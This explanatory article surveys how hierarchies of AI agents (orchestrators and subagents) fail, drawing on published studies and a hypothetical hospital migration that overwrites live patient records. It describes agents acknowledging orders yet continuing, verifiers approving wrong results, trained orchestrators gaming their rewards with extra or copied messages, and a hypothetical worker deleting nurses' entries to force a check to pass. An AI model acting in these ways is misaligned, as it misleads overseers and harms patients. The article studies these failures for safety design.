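# How Orchestrator and Subagent AI Systems Fail in Novel Emergencies

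## How orchestrators and subagents work, and what counts as a novel emergency

An orchestrator-subagent system is a hierarchy of AI agents. Each agent is a large language model running in a loop. It reads its input, takes an action such as searching a file or running a command, and uses the result to choose the next action. One agent, the orchestrator, splits a job into parts and assigns them to the others, called subagents or workers. Each subagent carries out its part and reports back, and the orchestrator combines the reports into a result.

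Teams vary widely in size. Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, runs up to 20 subagents at once by default, and these can start their own subagents, up to three layers down (Anthropic, *Create custom subagents*). *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) cites a swarm of up to 300 subagents from the company Moonshot. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes one lead agent and 999 helpers that together reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

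Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends the hierarchy as the starting point for most uses, but says it fits work whose sequence of steps the designers know in advance. An emergency that nobody planned for does not meet that condition. The outcome then depends heavily on who in the hierarchy has what information.

### One job, from request to result

In a hypothetical case, a hospital administrator assigns an orchestrator and its eight subagents to move patient records from an old database to a new one.

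The orchestrator starts by dividing the job among subagents. It might split the work by department, giving one subagent the pharmacy records and another the laboratory results. Some orchestrators only plan and delegate. In the data-analysis system that Sourati, Liu and colleagues tested in *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), the planner had no tools and could reach the data only through its specialist subagents.

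The orchestrator then sends each worker a brief that lists the tables to copy, the format to convert them to and what to report at the end. The documentation for Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, describes this message as the only channel from parent to subagent, so it has to include any file path, error message or decision the worker needs. For example, if the administrator mentioned halfway through a long conversation that the emergency department's old terminals keep crashing, the workers won't know unless the orchestrator puts it in their briefs.

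Each worker then begins with its own context window, the limited text that a model instance can take into account at one time. The window holds the brief, the worker's standing instructions and usually some general project files, but not the administrator's conversation with the orchestrator. (An exception is Claude Code's "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole conversation.) The worker reads rows, converts them, writes them to the new database and spot-checks the outcome, perhaps over hundreds of tool calls, and all of those results stay in its own window. It sends back only one final message, with the number of records copied and the number skipped for missing dates.

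The orchestrator collects eight such messages, combines them, and either sends a worker back to fix something or declares the job finished. Zhang treats a run like this as a graph of events (spawns, messages, tool calls, returns, aggregations) and identifies five decisions an orchestrator has to make: when to start a subagent, which subagent to give the work to, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. Deciding when to stop matters most in an emergency, but it has the least published work behind it. In a curated pool of 84 works, as of May 2026, Zhang found no explicit reinforcement-learning method for training it. Companies may train for it without publishing, and Zhang uses "stopping" to mean ending a run rather than making an emergency halt.

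### What each layer can see

A subagent receives its brief and the results from its own tools. The orchestrator has the briefs it wrote and the summaries that subagents returned. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) treats limiting information this way as a design principle, intended to prevent overload and confusion. It says subagents should receive only their own subtask, and the orchestrator should receive only a graph of how the tasks depend on one another, without the full history of the work.

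The orchestrator may see even less while the work is under way. When a Claude Code subagent runs in the background, the main agent receives its results in a notification on completion. If the user asks about progress before then, the main agent can report only that the subagent is still running. The user can open a worker's transcript and read it during the run, but they have to think to do so and, with eight workers, pick the right one.

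Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe a "coordination tax" on this arrangement in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. A single agent keeps everything in one stream of memory, while a team has to compress what it knows into messages, which loses information. Anthropic gives an example from code review. A subagent checking security finds a flaw in the login system that affects the work of another subagent judging the architecture. The orchestrator has to recognize the connection and pass the finding on. Anthropic warns that after several such handoffs, "critical details are often lost or summarized away".

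According to Anthropic's current documentation, named subagents can message one another, and a running subagent accepts corrections from the agent that launched it. A warning could therefore travel in either direction before the job ends, though an agent may not send one.

### Why people build them, and what they cost

Much of what subagents see is deliberately kept from the orchestrator, because models answer less well as their context fills with irrelevant text. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of a customer-support agent trying to diagnose a technical fault. Looking up an order can add more than 2,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) of purchase history to the agent's context. A subagent can do the lookup instead and return 50 to 100 tokens. This keeps irrelevant text out of the orchestrator's context, but it also leaves out anything odd that the subagent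 saw during the lookup.

Parallel work is the other main attraction. Eight workers can copy eight departments at once, and several researchers can search more widely than one. Splitting the job also lets each worker have a small set of tools and specialized instructions.

The bill is large. Anthropic's own tests typically found three to ten times the tokens of a single agent for equivalent tasks, because agents duplicate context, exchange messages and write summaries for one another. *ClawArena-Team* (2026), a benchmark of delegation, found that subagents account for the bulk of the token volume. In money, Sourati and colleagues measured what orchestration did to seven models on 1,514 data-analysis tasks, and the return on the extra spending varied enormously:

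| Habit of the model when working alone | Cost per task with orchestration | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Investigates the data before answering (the three strongest models) | 1.7 times | −5 points |
| Often answers without looking | 4.0 times | +23 points |
| Looks, but gives up early | 2.3 times | +2 points |

Larger teams also use more tokens in total. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents in its software-building tasks, but total use kept rising as the team grew. Martin's thousand agents worked for 28.7 hours and produced roughly 2 billion output tokens. At the list price of $40 per million in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), that output alone would cost about $80,000. Yet an earlier run with dozens of agents and an older model used three times as many tokens on the same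 theorem, so the number of agents is a poor guide to token use when the model also changes.

Some of the benefit comes from the structure, not just the larger budget. *SwarmBench* (2026) gave a single agent the same budget as a swarm, which helped on most tasks but did not account for all of the swarm's advantage. A team can also be quicker. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a team of small models answered in 7.9 seconds on average, compared with 21.8 for a single model of the same size, which had to re-read its whole history at every turn.

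Every message between agents uses tokens and takes up space in the recipient's context window, so designers have a reason to keep reports short. This matters in emergencies because a short report has little room for an observation that nobody asked for.

### Chains and flat groups

The hospital's system is a hub-and-spoke, in which every worker is linked to the orchestrator but not to other workers. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. Anthropic compares the result to a game of telephone. It reports an experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer in which the subagents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. A warning raised late in a chain also has no natural way to reach the earlier stages.

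A flat group has no coordinator. Its members read and write a shared store, so a finding is immediately available to all of them and the group can keep working if it loses any one agent. However, agents duplicate work, and sometimes two of them get stuck in a loop of responding to each other's notes. Many real systems are mixtures. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes agent teams in which a lead assigns work but teammates also message each other directly. According to Anthropic's cost documentation, such teams use about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when the teammates draft plans before acting.

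Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a defined input and output, but struggle when they have to deal with one another as peers. A hub-and-spoke system normally requires only the first kind of cooperation, so hierarchy suits current models in this respect. But a subagent that has found something alarming no longer fits the role of a tool, because its most valuable output is one the orchestrator never requested.

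### What makes an emergency novel

In the hospital example, the orchestrator's plan assumes that the new database stays unused until the official switch on Sunday. On Friday night the emergency department's old terminals fail, and the staff there begin entering patients straight into the new system. The eight workers have no information about this and keep copying old records into the same database. While spot-checking its rows, the pharmacy worker finds that an older record has replaced a drug allergy entered ten minutes earlier. The migration is overwriting live patient data, even though every command has returned "success".

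Call an event a novel emergency if it passes three tests:

- **The plan did not foresee it.** No brief mentions live entries, and no rule covers them.
- **Retrying does not help.** If the worker runs its last command again, it overwrites the allergy again.
- **Carrying on does harm.** Each further batch can erase something that a doctor needs tonight.

A routine fault fails at least one of these tests, usually the first two. When an error cuts off a Claude Code subagent mid-response, the software prompts it to continue. If the subagent's model becomes unavailable, the software can switch it to another. If the run still fails, the main agent receives the error and can try again later. Engineers expected all of these faults. The hospital's system would recover from a database timeout in the same way, without anyone needing to rethink anything.

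An event can be an emergency in the everyday sense without being novel to the system that handles it. *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) puts an orchestrator in charge of robots in a simulated city where a fire is spreading and people need an escort to safety. The software calls the orchestrator again when a robot cannot complete its task, when all the robots have finished, or when the map changes in a way that the user declared relevant beforehand, such as the appearance of new evacuees. The system is therefore set up to respond to new evacuees, but it might have no trigger for a bridge collapse that no user had listed.

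Whether an event is novel therefore depends on what the plan anticipated. If the briefs had included the line "stop if a row in the new database is more recent than its source", the vanishing allergy would have triggered that rule and would not have been novel. Many surprises pass only the first test. For example, a worker might find an extra table of parking permits that nobody foresaw, but it can carry on without harming anyone.

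### Six steps to a good outcome

For Friday night to end well, six things have to happen, and each can fail.

1. **Notice.** The pharmacy worker has to look at what it is replacing. Its brief asks only for a count of copied records.
2. **Recognize the importance.** It has to read the missing allergy as a danger and not as leftover test data, although its brief describes the new database as empty.
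3. **Report.** It has to send word at once, and plainly. A worker that saves the news for its final message may be an hour late, and "some conflicts in pharmacy" would undersell it.
4. **Replan.** The orchestrator has to see that the whole plan rests on a false assumption, where it could easily file the report as one worker's local problem.
5. **Stop the others.** Seven workers are still writing. Each has to receive the order and obey it.
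6. **Tell a human.** Doctors are treating patients from damaged records, and only the staff can warn them or go back to paper.

Even if each of the six steps usually works, the system as a whole may not be safe. If each step worked 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed only about 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶). Real steps are not independent, since a clear report makes a good replan more likely, and a worker with a direct line to the hospital could bypass several of them.

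There is evidence that agents can do one of these steps well and still fail at another. In the study by Sourati and colleagues, the models that investigate carefully flagged uncertainty far less often under orchestration than when they worked alone, and a verifier, a separate agent that checked results, approved 87 percent of their wrong answers. Agents can also be slow to replan after noticing a change. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) report in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* that agents often continue with outdated plans long after the evidence shows that a partner has changed course. They measure a "belief-action gap", the share of decisions in which an agent correctly estimates what its partner is doing but acts in a way that does not fit that estimate.

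The fifth step has several parts. *When the Plan Changes* (Kim, Agichtein and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between receiving a notice, acknowledging it, adopting the new goal and relaying the notice to others. In its example, two agents are repairing a water network when an authorized update gives priority to delivering bottled water. One agent replies "Understood" but spends its next turn on the repair. The other has lost its connection, so it never receives the update and keeps repairing. Their repair work looks the same from outside, though only the first agent had the chance to change. An orchestrator that counts seven acknowledgments on Friday night therefore can't conclude that seven workers have stopped writing.

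### How close the evidence comes

Hardly anyone has staged an event that passes all three tests and then watched a hierarchy go through all six steps. Researchers mostly use stand-ins. Some inject a fault, such as a corrupted message or a broken worker. Some hide a harm in the material and see whether any agent raises it. Others give agents conflicting orders or suddenly change the environment mid-run. Each method covers only part of the problem. Hiding a harm tests whether agents notice and report it, but often there is no running operation for them to halt. A sudden change tests whether they can replan, though the experimenters may announce the change.

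Kim and colleagues gave their agents a notice with a verified sender and a stated new goal, so the first two steps were done before the test began. In a comparison of 16 episodes, each with one language-model agent and two fixed, scripted partners, they tried a guard that made the agent send pending notices before doing any more local work. The team finished in all four held-out settings with the guard, but in only one of four with an assisted baseline that lacked it. The result is encouraging for relaying news, but the sample is tiny, and the researchers say it does not establish how reliable frontier models are or whether a team can adapt on its own.

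Fuller tests are possible because an event counts as novel if the system's plan did not account for it, regardless of what the experimenter knew. An experimenter can therefore repeat the same surprise a hundred times, using fresh model instances with no memory of earlier runs. Human crews would know what was coming after the first drill.

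## Fourteen failure modes found in ordinary tasks

Teams of agents often fail even when nothing unexpected happens. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested open-source multi-agent frameworks on programming, mathematics and general-assistant tasks, and measured failure rates from 41 to 86.7 percent. They sorted the problems they found into fourteen failure modes, called MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy).

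None of the tasks was an emergency, but an agent that doesn't share a useful fact while fixing a bug may also fail to share a warning. The fourteen modes are therefore a good first list of what could go wrong at the hospital on Friday night.

### How the researchers built the list

Six experts read 150 traces, the full logs of individual runs, from five frameworks. The logs averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. The experts started without a hypothesis. They noted each failure they saw, compared it with earlier ones and grouped similar cases until further traces showed nothing new.

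Next they checked whether different people would apply the labels in the same way. In each of three rounds, three annotators independently labelled five traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. In the final rounds their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That figure comes from a small set of traces, labelled by people who had refined the definitions together. On two frameworks not used to build the list, kappa was 0.79.

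Reading every log by hand would have taken too long, so a language model (OpenAI's o1) labelled all 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. Compared with human experts, it found 77 percent of the failures they had marked, and 83 percent of its own marks were correct. Its kappa with the experts was 0.77. Automated labels can be unstable, so MAST's percentages are best read as rough estimates. In tests for *MAESTRO* (2026), an evaluation suite for multi-agent systems, several judge models given the same answers and definitions disagreed on why runs had failed.

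### The modes, and the steps they would block

Cemri and colleagues group the modes into three categories. System design accounts for 44.2 percent of the failures, misalignment between agents for 32.4 percent and verification for 23.5 percent. One run can contain several failures.

The last column of the table is this reference's addition and is not part of MAST. It shows which of the six steps to a good outcome each failure mode would most likely block.

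| Category | Failure mode | What happens | Share | Step blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Disobeying the task specification | An agent breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% | Stop the others |
| Design | Disobeying the role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% | Report |
| Design | Step repetition | An agent redoes finished work | 15.7% | Replan |
| Design | Loss of conversation history | An agent falls back to an earlier state | 2.8% | Replan |
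| Design | Unaware of termination conditions | Agents do not recognize when to stop | 12.4% | Stop the others |
| Misalignment | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts and loses its progress | 2.2% | Replan |
| Misalignment | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent guesses when information is missing | 6.8% | Recognize |
| Misalignment | Task derailment | An agent drifts to a different problem | 7.4% | Replan |
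| Misalignment | Information withholding | An agent keeps back a fact that others need | 0.85% | Report |
| Misalignment | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards what a colleague sent | 1.9% | Replan, stop the others |
| Misalignment | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent reasons one way and acts another | 13.2% | Report, stop the others |
| Verification | Premature termination | Work ends before it is complete | 6.2% | Tell a human |
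| Verification | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2% | Notice |
| Verification | Incorrect verification | A check approves a wrong result | 9.1% | Notice |

The match is weakest for the first and last steps. The verification modes concern an agent's checks on the team's own work, so none of them quite covers a worker that overlooks a nurse's new entry in the database. No mode covers a failure to alert a human either, though premature termination is the nearest, since the run might end before anyone has phoned the ward.

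The share of each failure mode would also change in an emergency. Information withholding makes up less than one percent of the failures, but in benchmark problems one agent rarely has a vital fact that nobody has asked about.

### What the failures look like in a log

HyperAgent, a system for fixing software, has a planner that directs a navigator, an editor and an executor. In one run, the navigator found a possible fix for a bug but sent the planner only the relevant code, not the fix. Later, the executor mentioned that its test output was "just an example", but the planner overlooked this, thanked the executor for running the test and treated the test as passed.

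In a system built on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, a supervisor directs one agent per app. The phone agent needed a username in a particular format but did not tell the supervisor. The supervisor did not ask, and the login failed repeatedly.

In a third run, two agents received a mathematics problem that lacked the numbers needed to solve it. One agent correctly pointed this out. The other told it to continue, and gave the same reply each time the first agent repeated the objection. An orchestrator with a fixed script can respond the same way to a worker's valid objection.

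In the last example, an agent had calculated that a painter needed 14 more hours. It reviewed a colleague's solution, agreed that the correct figure was 49, and then gave 14 as its final answer. This is similar to the case of the agent that replied "Understood" and continued its repair.

Some modes may be more damaging than others. Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of two frameworks, ChatDev and MetaGPT. Information withholding and unawareness of termination conditions appeared only in failed runs, while incorrect verification was also common in successful ones. But the percentages are consistent with a sample of about 30 runs per framework, and if that is the sample size, the difference in withholding is a single run in each.

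### Frameworks fail in different ways

The frameworks ran on different benchmarks, so their overall failure rates cannot be used to rank them, but their typical failures differ. The AppWorld system, which has a hub-and-spoke design, often stopped too early. Cemri and colleagues suggest that without a predefined workflow, its agents had no obvious point at which to finish. OpenManus tended to repeat steps. HyperAgent did too, and it also approved wrong results.

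One comparison does hold the model and tasks fixed. ChatDev and MetaGPT both simulate a software company, and both ran on GPT-4o. MetaGPT had 60 to 68 percent fewer design and alignment failures than ChatDev but 1.56 times as many verification failures, probably because MetaGPT gives its agents detailed operating procedures, while ChatDev has separate phases for testing and review.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) criticizes MAST because it does not let a developer predict from a system's design alone which of the fourteen modes the system will show. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) adds that methods for diagnosing failures, including MAST, rely mainly on logs and do not explicitly account for the system's topology. This is a serious gap for an emergency planner because the topology determines whether a warning has any route to the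 agents that need it.

### What redesign gained

Cemri and colleagues then tried to repair two of the frameworks without changing the model. In AG2, whose agents solve problems by conversation, they first rewrote the prompt to include a verification section. They then tried a new structure with a solver, a coder and a verifier, in which only the verifier could end the discussion. In ChatDev, the chief product officer agent had been ending talks with the chief executive agent too soon, so they rewrote the roles to let only senior agents close a conversation. They also tried a new structure that sent work back for revision until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that it satisfied every review or the revisions reached a fixed limit.

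| System and tasks | Original | Better prompts | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 with GPT-4, school mathematics | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, school mathematics | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| ChatDev, 32 small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval (short coding problems) | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |

The largest gain, 15.6 percentage points, meant five more working programs out of 32, and 19 still failed. The new structure for AG2 made no significant difference with GPT-4 but helped with GPT-4o, so how much a redesign helps depends partly on the model.

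The new ChatDev structure also let an agent keep a run going until the work was good enough. None of the redesigns tested the power to halt work that looks fine, which an emergency requires.

### What benchmark runs leave out

A benchmark task has a fixed question and standard for a correct answer, and its circumstances do not change while the agents work. Cemri and colleagues staged no unforeseen events, and no one is harmed when agents carry on with a faulty chess program. Their data therefore show weaknesses that an emergency could expose, but not how often it would expose them.

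Failures could well be more frequent in an emergency. With the same model, AG2 averaged about 2.2 labelled failures per run on school mathematics and 3.1 on olympiad problems. An emergency is also harder than the original job, though in a different way.

Most of the traces come from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and models of similar age, several generations behind those of late 2026. MAST also does not measure how far one agent's error spreads, and tests that deliberately inject its failure modes came later. A more recent taxonomy, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), looks closely at how errors persist through several rounds of discussion. It covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, and it calls for validation in deployed systems.

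### Most failures traced to the orchestrator

MAST classifies what went wrong, but a designer also has to know whether to fix the orchestrator or the workers. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, ICML 2026) examined four systems in which GPT-4o directed workers based on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, using benchmarks of web browsing, research, coding and question answering. Human annotators assigned each failure to the orchestrator if the error was in planning or choosing a worker, and to a worker if the error was in using tools.

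On average, the orchestrator caused 67.7 percent of the failures. Its share was highest, at 79.0 percent, in a system that retrieved documents to answer questions, where it often could not reconcile conflicting reports from its workers. Its share was lowest, at 63.8 percent, in a web-browsing system, because workers ran into broken image links and unexpected page content. If the average weights the four systems equally, the orchestrator's share was about 64 percent in each of the other two, which were for research reports and coding.

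These shares probably overstate how badly orchestrators perform. Zhu and colleagues note that an orchestrator can often make up for a worker's mistake by rearranging the remaining tasks. This adds to its load, and if it later loses track and fails, the failure counts against the orchestrator even though a worker's mistake came first. They saw this in the logs, where orchestrators sometimes detected an anomaly and changed the plan, but commonly lost track of the task's state and ended up in a loop or stopped too early. In the hospital, an orchestrator might respond sensibly to the pharmacy worker's warning and then fail to account for the laboratory worker, which is still writing.

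Developers' complaints also often concern orchestration. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) collected 22,848 closed issues (problem reports and requests) from 21 projects for *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. A language model picked out 2,335 that seemed to concern multi-agent behaviour, and manual review cut these to 944. Orchestration and execution was the largest category, at 22.0 percent, followed by memory and state at 14.7 percent. Problems with the model itself made up only 1.6 percent.

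The individual reports describe faults that would matter in an emergency:

- A subagent could not hand control back to the main agent.
- One agent ended its work, but the program kept running.
- A team lost its shared context whenever work passed to the next agent.
- Parallel agents updated a shared record, and some of their contributions disappeared from the final version.

An agent with excellent judgment could still fail in any of these systems, because the software might lose the agent's warning or ignore its order to stop. But the 1.6 percent figure is weak evidence of how good the models' judgment is. People use these issue trackers to report faults in a framework, and a developer whose agent makes a poor decision may rewrite the prompt instead of reporting it.

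### Correct workers with impossible tasks

MAST covers faults in how agents behave and work together, while *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) describes a worker that does everything right but cannot succeed. The paper draws on 147 incidents from a production platform where agents write, test and repair software. The team that ran the platform recorded the incidents as they happened, and in most cases confirmed the cause by removing the fix and reproducing the failure.

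In twelve incidents, the platform's own checks blocked correct work. In the most wasteful one, the platform misdiagnosed a fault and restricted a worker to the wrong files. The worker could not edit or even read the file that contained the fault, and it used 107 turns without a single accepted change. In another, records left over from earlier attempts made a test fail no matter how good the new code was.

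Such a worker can look incompetent to the orchestrator, which may try again or assign a stronger model even though the fault lies in the task. The same could happen in the hospital if the pharmacy worker is allowed to finish only when the old and new databases match. They will never match while nurses keep adding patients, and a persistent worker might even delete the nurses' entries to make them match.

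Success messages also hid a failure. A verifier agent made the same tool call 54 times in eleven minutes. Every call succeeded, so the platform's error alarms had nothing to detect, and the loop ended only when a human stopped it. The hospital's workers face a similar problem, because each command that erases a live record returns "success".

Automatic stopping can interrupt useful work. One detector was supposed to halt repairs that were making no progress, but its signal stayed the same whether a worker had fixed four defects or none. It stopped repairs on the third round even when they were nearly complete, and one run fell from six working components to three.

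One of the platform's incidents resembles a small novel emergency. When two components had a fault, the platform sent repair work to five, and three of the workers broke correct code. The designers had not foreseen this, repeating the repair would have sent the same workers back to the same code, and continuing did damage, though only to software under construction. Shaikh and colleagues warn against using their records to infer how often failures occur, because the records come from one unusually strict platform and favour incidents interesting enough to write down.

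### Failures that training can introduce

The orchestrators discussed so far were general-purpose models instructed to coordinate. Some developers now train orchestrators by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many runs and receives a reward for good ones. Zhang describes several ways this training goes wrong.

An orchestrator may stop delegating once training phases out its extra reward for parallel work. If the whole team shares one reward, it may send nearly everything to a single worker that is slightly better than the rest. If a judge scores each message, the orchestrator can get more reward by sending more messages. It can also copy workers' summaries into its own record, which looks like progress but adds no information. In an emergency, relying on fewer workers would leave fewer agents able to notice trouble, and the extra messages and copied summaries could make a warning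 harder to find.

Team size can also change after training. Moonshot reported training with up to 100 subagents and later described a swarm of 300. Zhang found little research on whether skills learned with one team size carry over to another.

Without explicit training in when to stop, the systems in Zhang's survey continue until an outside check confirms the answer or they reach a step limit. Zhang proposes training an orchestrator to compare the expected benefit of one more step with its cost. This would probably save money on ordinary jobs, but on Friday night it could lead the orchestrator to continue when it should stop. Copying another batch costs little and brings the migration closer to completion, so the orchestrator would keep going unless its training also penalized harm to patients.

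### Will better models remove these failures?

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models will not be enough. They point to their redesigns, which improved results with the same model, and to human organizations, where capable people can still fail catastrophically within a bad structure. But their data also contains good evidence for the other side. They ran ChatDev and MetaGPT with two open models, the weaker CodeLlama 7B and the stronger Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, 100 times in each combination:

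| Failure mode (runs out of 100) | ChatDev, weaker model | ChatDev, stronger model | MetaGPT, weaker model | MetaGPT, stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task derailment | 76 | 9 | 57 | 0 |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 42 | 2 | 40 | 12 |
| Incorrect verification | 69 | 12 | 56 | 32 |
| Step repetition | 97 | 96 | 99 | 35 |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 97 | 94 | 76 | 3 |

The stronger model nearly eliminated derailment in both frameworks. It also greatly reduced repetition and failures to recognize when to stop in MetaGPT, but barely changed them in ChatDev, apparently because something in ChatDev's design kept the better model from reducing these failures. A flawed design can therefore hide an improvement in the model, and even a good one may achieve little until the model is strong enough to use it.

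Newer models still show some of the same failures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to three of them in a system for automated investigations. Step repetition was the most common failure for all three, with 36 instances for Gemini 3 Flash and 86 for GPT-OSS-120B. Gemini wrongly approved a result in 66 percent of its failed runs and 14 percent of its successful ones.

Training models directly to collaborate has helped a little. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) reports that this training reduced the share of conversations with coordination failures from 67.8 to 62.0 percent, and the share with verification or termination failures from 58.8 to 53.5 percent. The models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones might gain more or less.

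More reasoning does not always make a better orchestrator. Zhu and colleagues also tested a range of models as orchestrators on 679 synthetic tasks with seven workers. When they switched GPT-5 from high to low reasoning effort, it used about 69 percent fewer tokens and its rate of correct steps rose from 25 to 30 percent. They attribute this to long reasoning, which crowds out the workers' reports in the context window. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 97 out of 100 at detecting and recovering from workers' errors but completed only 29 percent of the tasks, so handling individual errors well is evidently not enough to complete a whole task. However, all the models were given the same prompts, which may have suited some better than others, and stronger models have since appeared.

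Better models remove many of these failures, and the thousand-agent proof run shows how much a strong model can do in a hierarchy built around it. In an emergency, better models would probably help more with some steps than others. Recognizing that a missing allergy is dangerous depends mostly on the model. Reporting it and stopping the other workers depend more on design, because a worker needs a way to send an unrequested message and the orchestrator needs a way to halt seven workers mid-task. A capable worker might get around a missing channel by refusing to continue, but none of these studies tested this.

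## Whether a coordinator contains errors or spreads them

An orchestrator receives every worker's report, so it is well placed to catch a mistake before it affects the result. It also writes every worker's brief, so its own mistakes can reach the whole team. The findings of two studies seem to conflict on which effect is stronger. Kim and colleagues found in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that errors multiplied 17.2 times among agents working separately but 4.4 times under an orchestrator. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a planted phrase reached every member of a team with an orchestrator at its centre.

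The results are compatible. They differ mainly because an orchestrator can stop a false claim only if it has something to check the claim against. In a novel emergency, it may have nothing to use for that check.

### The same agents in five arrangements

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and a final step merges their answers.
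- **Centralized:** an orchestrator directs three subagents for up to five rounds.
- **Decentralized:** three agents debate for three rounds, and each reads what the others write.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the subagents, which can also exchange some messages directly.

The first version, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations, each a combination of model, arrangement and benchmark. It used four benchmarks, and a later revision extended the study to 260 configurations on six. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Prompts and tools stayed the same, and every arrangement had the same total reasoning budget, on average 4,800 tokens per task, so the agents in a team had to split the amount that a single agent could use alone.

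On the original four benchmarks, success changed as follows relative to a single agent:

| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −41% |

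The 81 percent gain on financial analysis is a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 percent of tasks. Financial analysis splits easily, since one agent can study revenue while another studies costs. In PlanCraft, each step uses up materials and changes what the next step can do. Friday night at the hospital is more like PlanCraft because the nurses and the eight workers all change the same database. What one worker knows about it can be out of date a moment later.

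The best-supported finding in the revised study is that extra agents help less, and can do harm, once a single agent solves about 45 percent of the tasks. But four agents in the study shared only 4,800 tokens, or about 1,200 each, while the thousand agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem averaged about 2 million output tokens each. The losses from splitting a job could be much smaller when every agent has more tokens to work with.

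### What "17.2 times" measures

On the original four benchmarks, the single agent failed 53.4 percent of the tasks, independent teams failed 63.0 percent, and centralized teams failed 53.7 percent. Independent teams therefore failed 1.2 times as often as the single agent, and centralized teams failed almost exactly as often. The figure of 17.2 cannot mean that independent agents give a wrong answer 17.2 times as often as a single agent, because even a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.9 times as often.

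The confusion comes from the study's first version, which defined error amplification as the ratio of a team's failure rate to a single agent's. In the revision, Kim and colleagues define that ratio separately and describe the 17.2 and 4.4 as a "trace-level" measure, obtained by analysing the tokens in the agents' logs. These two figures therefore seem to measure how errors build up in the agents' working text, and most of that build-up evidently does not change whether the final answer is right.

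They also fitted a regression to see what predicts success. The coefficient for error amplification was 0.014, not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.658). The first version reported that amplification did more damage on tasks with many tools, but in the revision this effect was not distinguishable from zero either (p = 0.332). There was some sign that amplification matters more on tasks a single agent does well, but this result was no longer significant after correcting for the number of effects tested.

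This does not prove that errors are harmless when they spread. The regression used a single amplification value for each arrangement, across every model and benchmark. With only five distinct values, it could hardly separate the effect of amplification from the effects of everything else that differs between the arrangements.

More direct evidence suggests that checking helps modestly. Teams in which an orchestrator or peers reviewed the work made 22.7 percent fewer factual errors on average than a single agent. Orchestrators helped most with forgotten context, such as when an agent failed to use a fact established earlier. The rate of these errors was 8.3 percent in centralized teams, compared with 15.8 to 25.2 percent for single agents and 24.1 percent for independent teams.

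However, an orchestrator's review could not make up for weak workers. When Kim and colleagues mixed a strong and a weak model from the same company on web research, teams did better with the strong model as the workers than as the orchestrator, but only by 2 to 5 percentage points on 100 tasks. Independent agents also do not always do worse than a single agent. With Gemini 3.0 Pro, a newer model that the researchers tested separately, independent agents solved 40 percent of the web research tasks and a single agent solved 36 percent.

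### The time a coordinator takes

A single agent needed 7.2 turns per task on average, and a centralized team needed 27.7, or 3.8 times as many. If each turn took 15 seconds and the turns ran one after another, the single agent would finish in under two minutes and the team in about seven. Subagents can work in parallel, so the real gap would be smaller.

Parallel work does little to speed up a warning, though. The pharmacy worker has to report, then the orchestrator has to decide, and then it has to send the order to the other seven, which keep writing in the meantime. Kim and colleagues counted turns for whole tasks and did not time a warning, so their figures show that coordination is slow but not how long an emergency stop would take.

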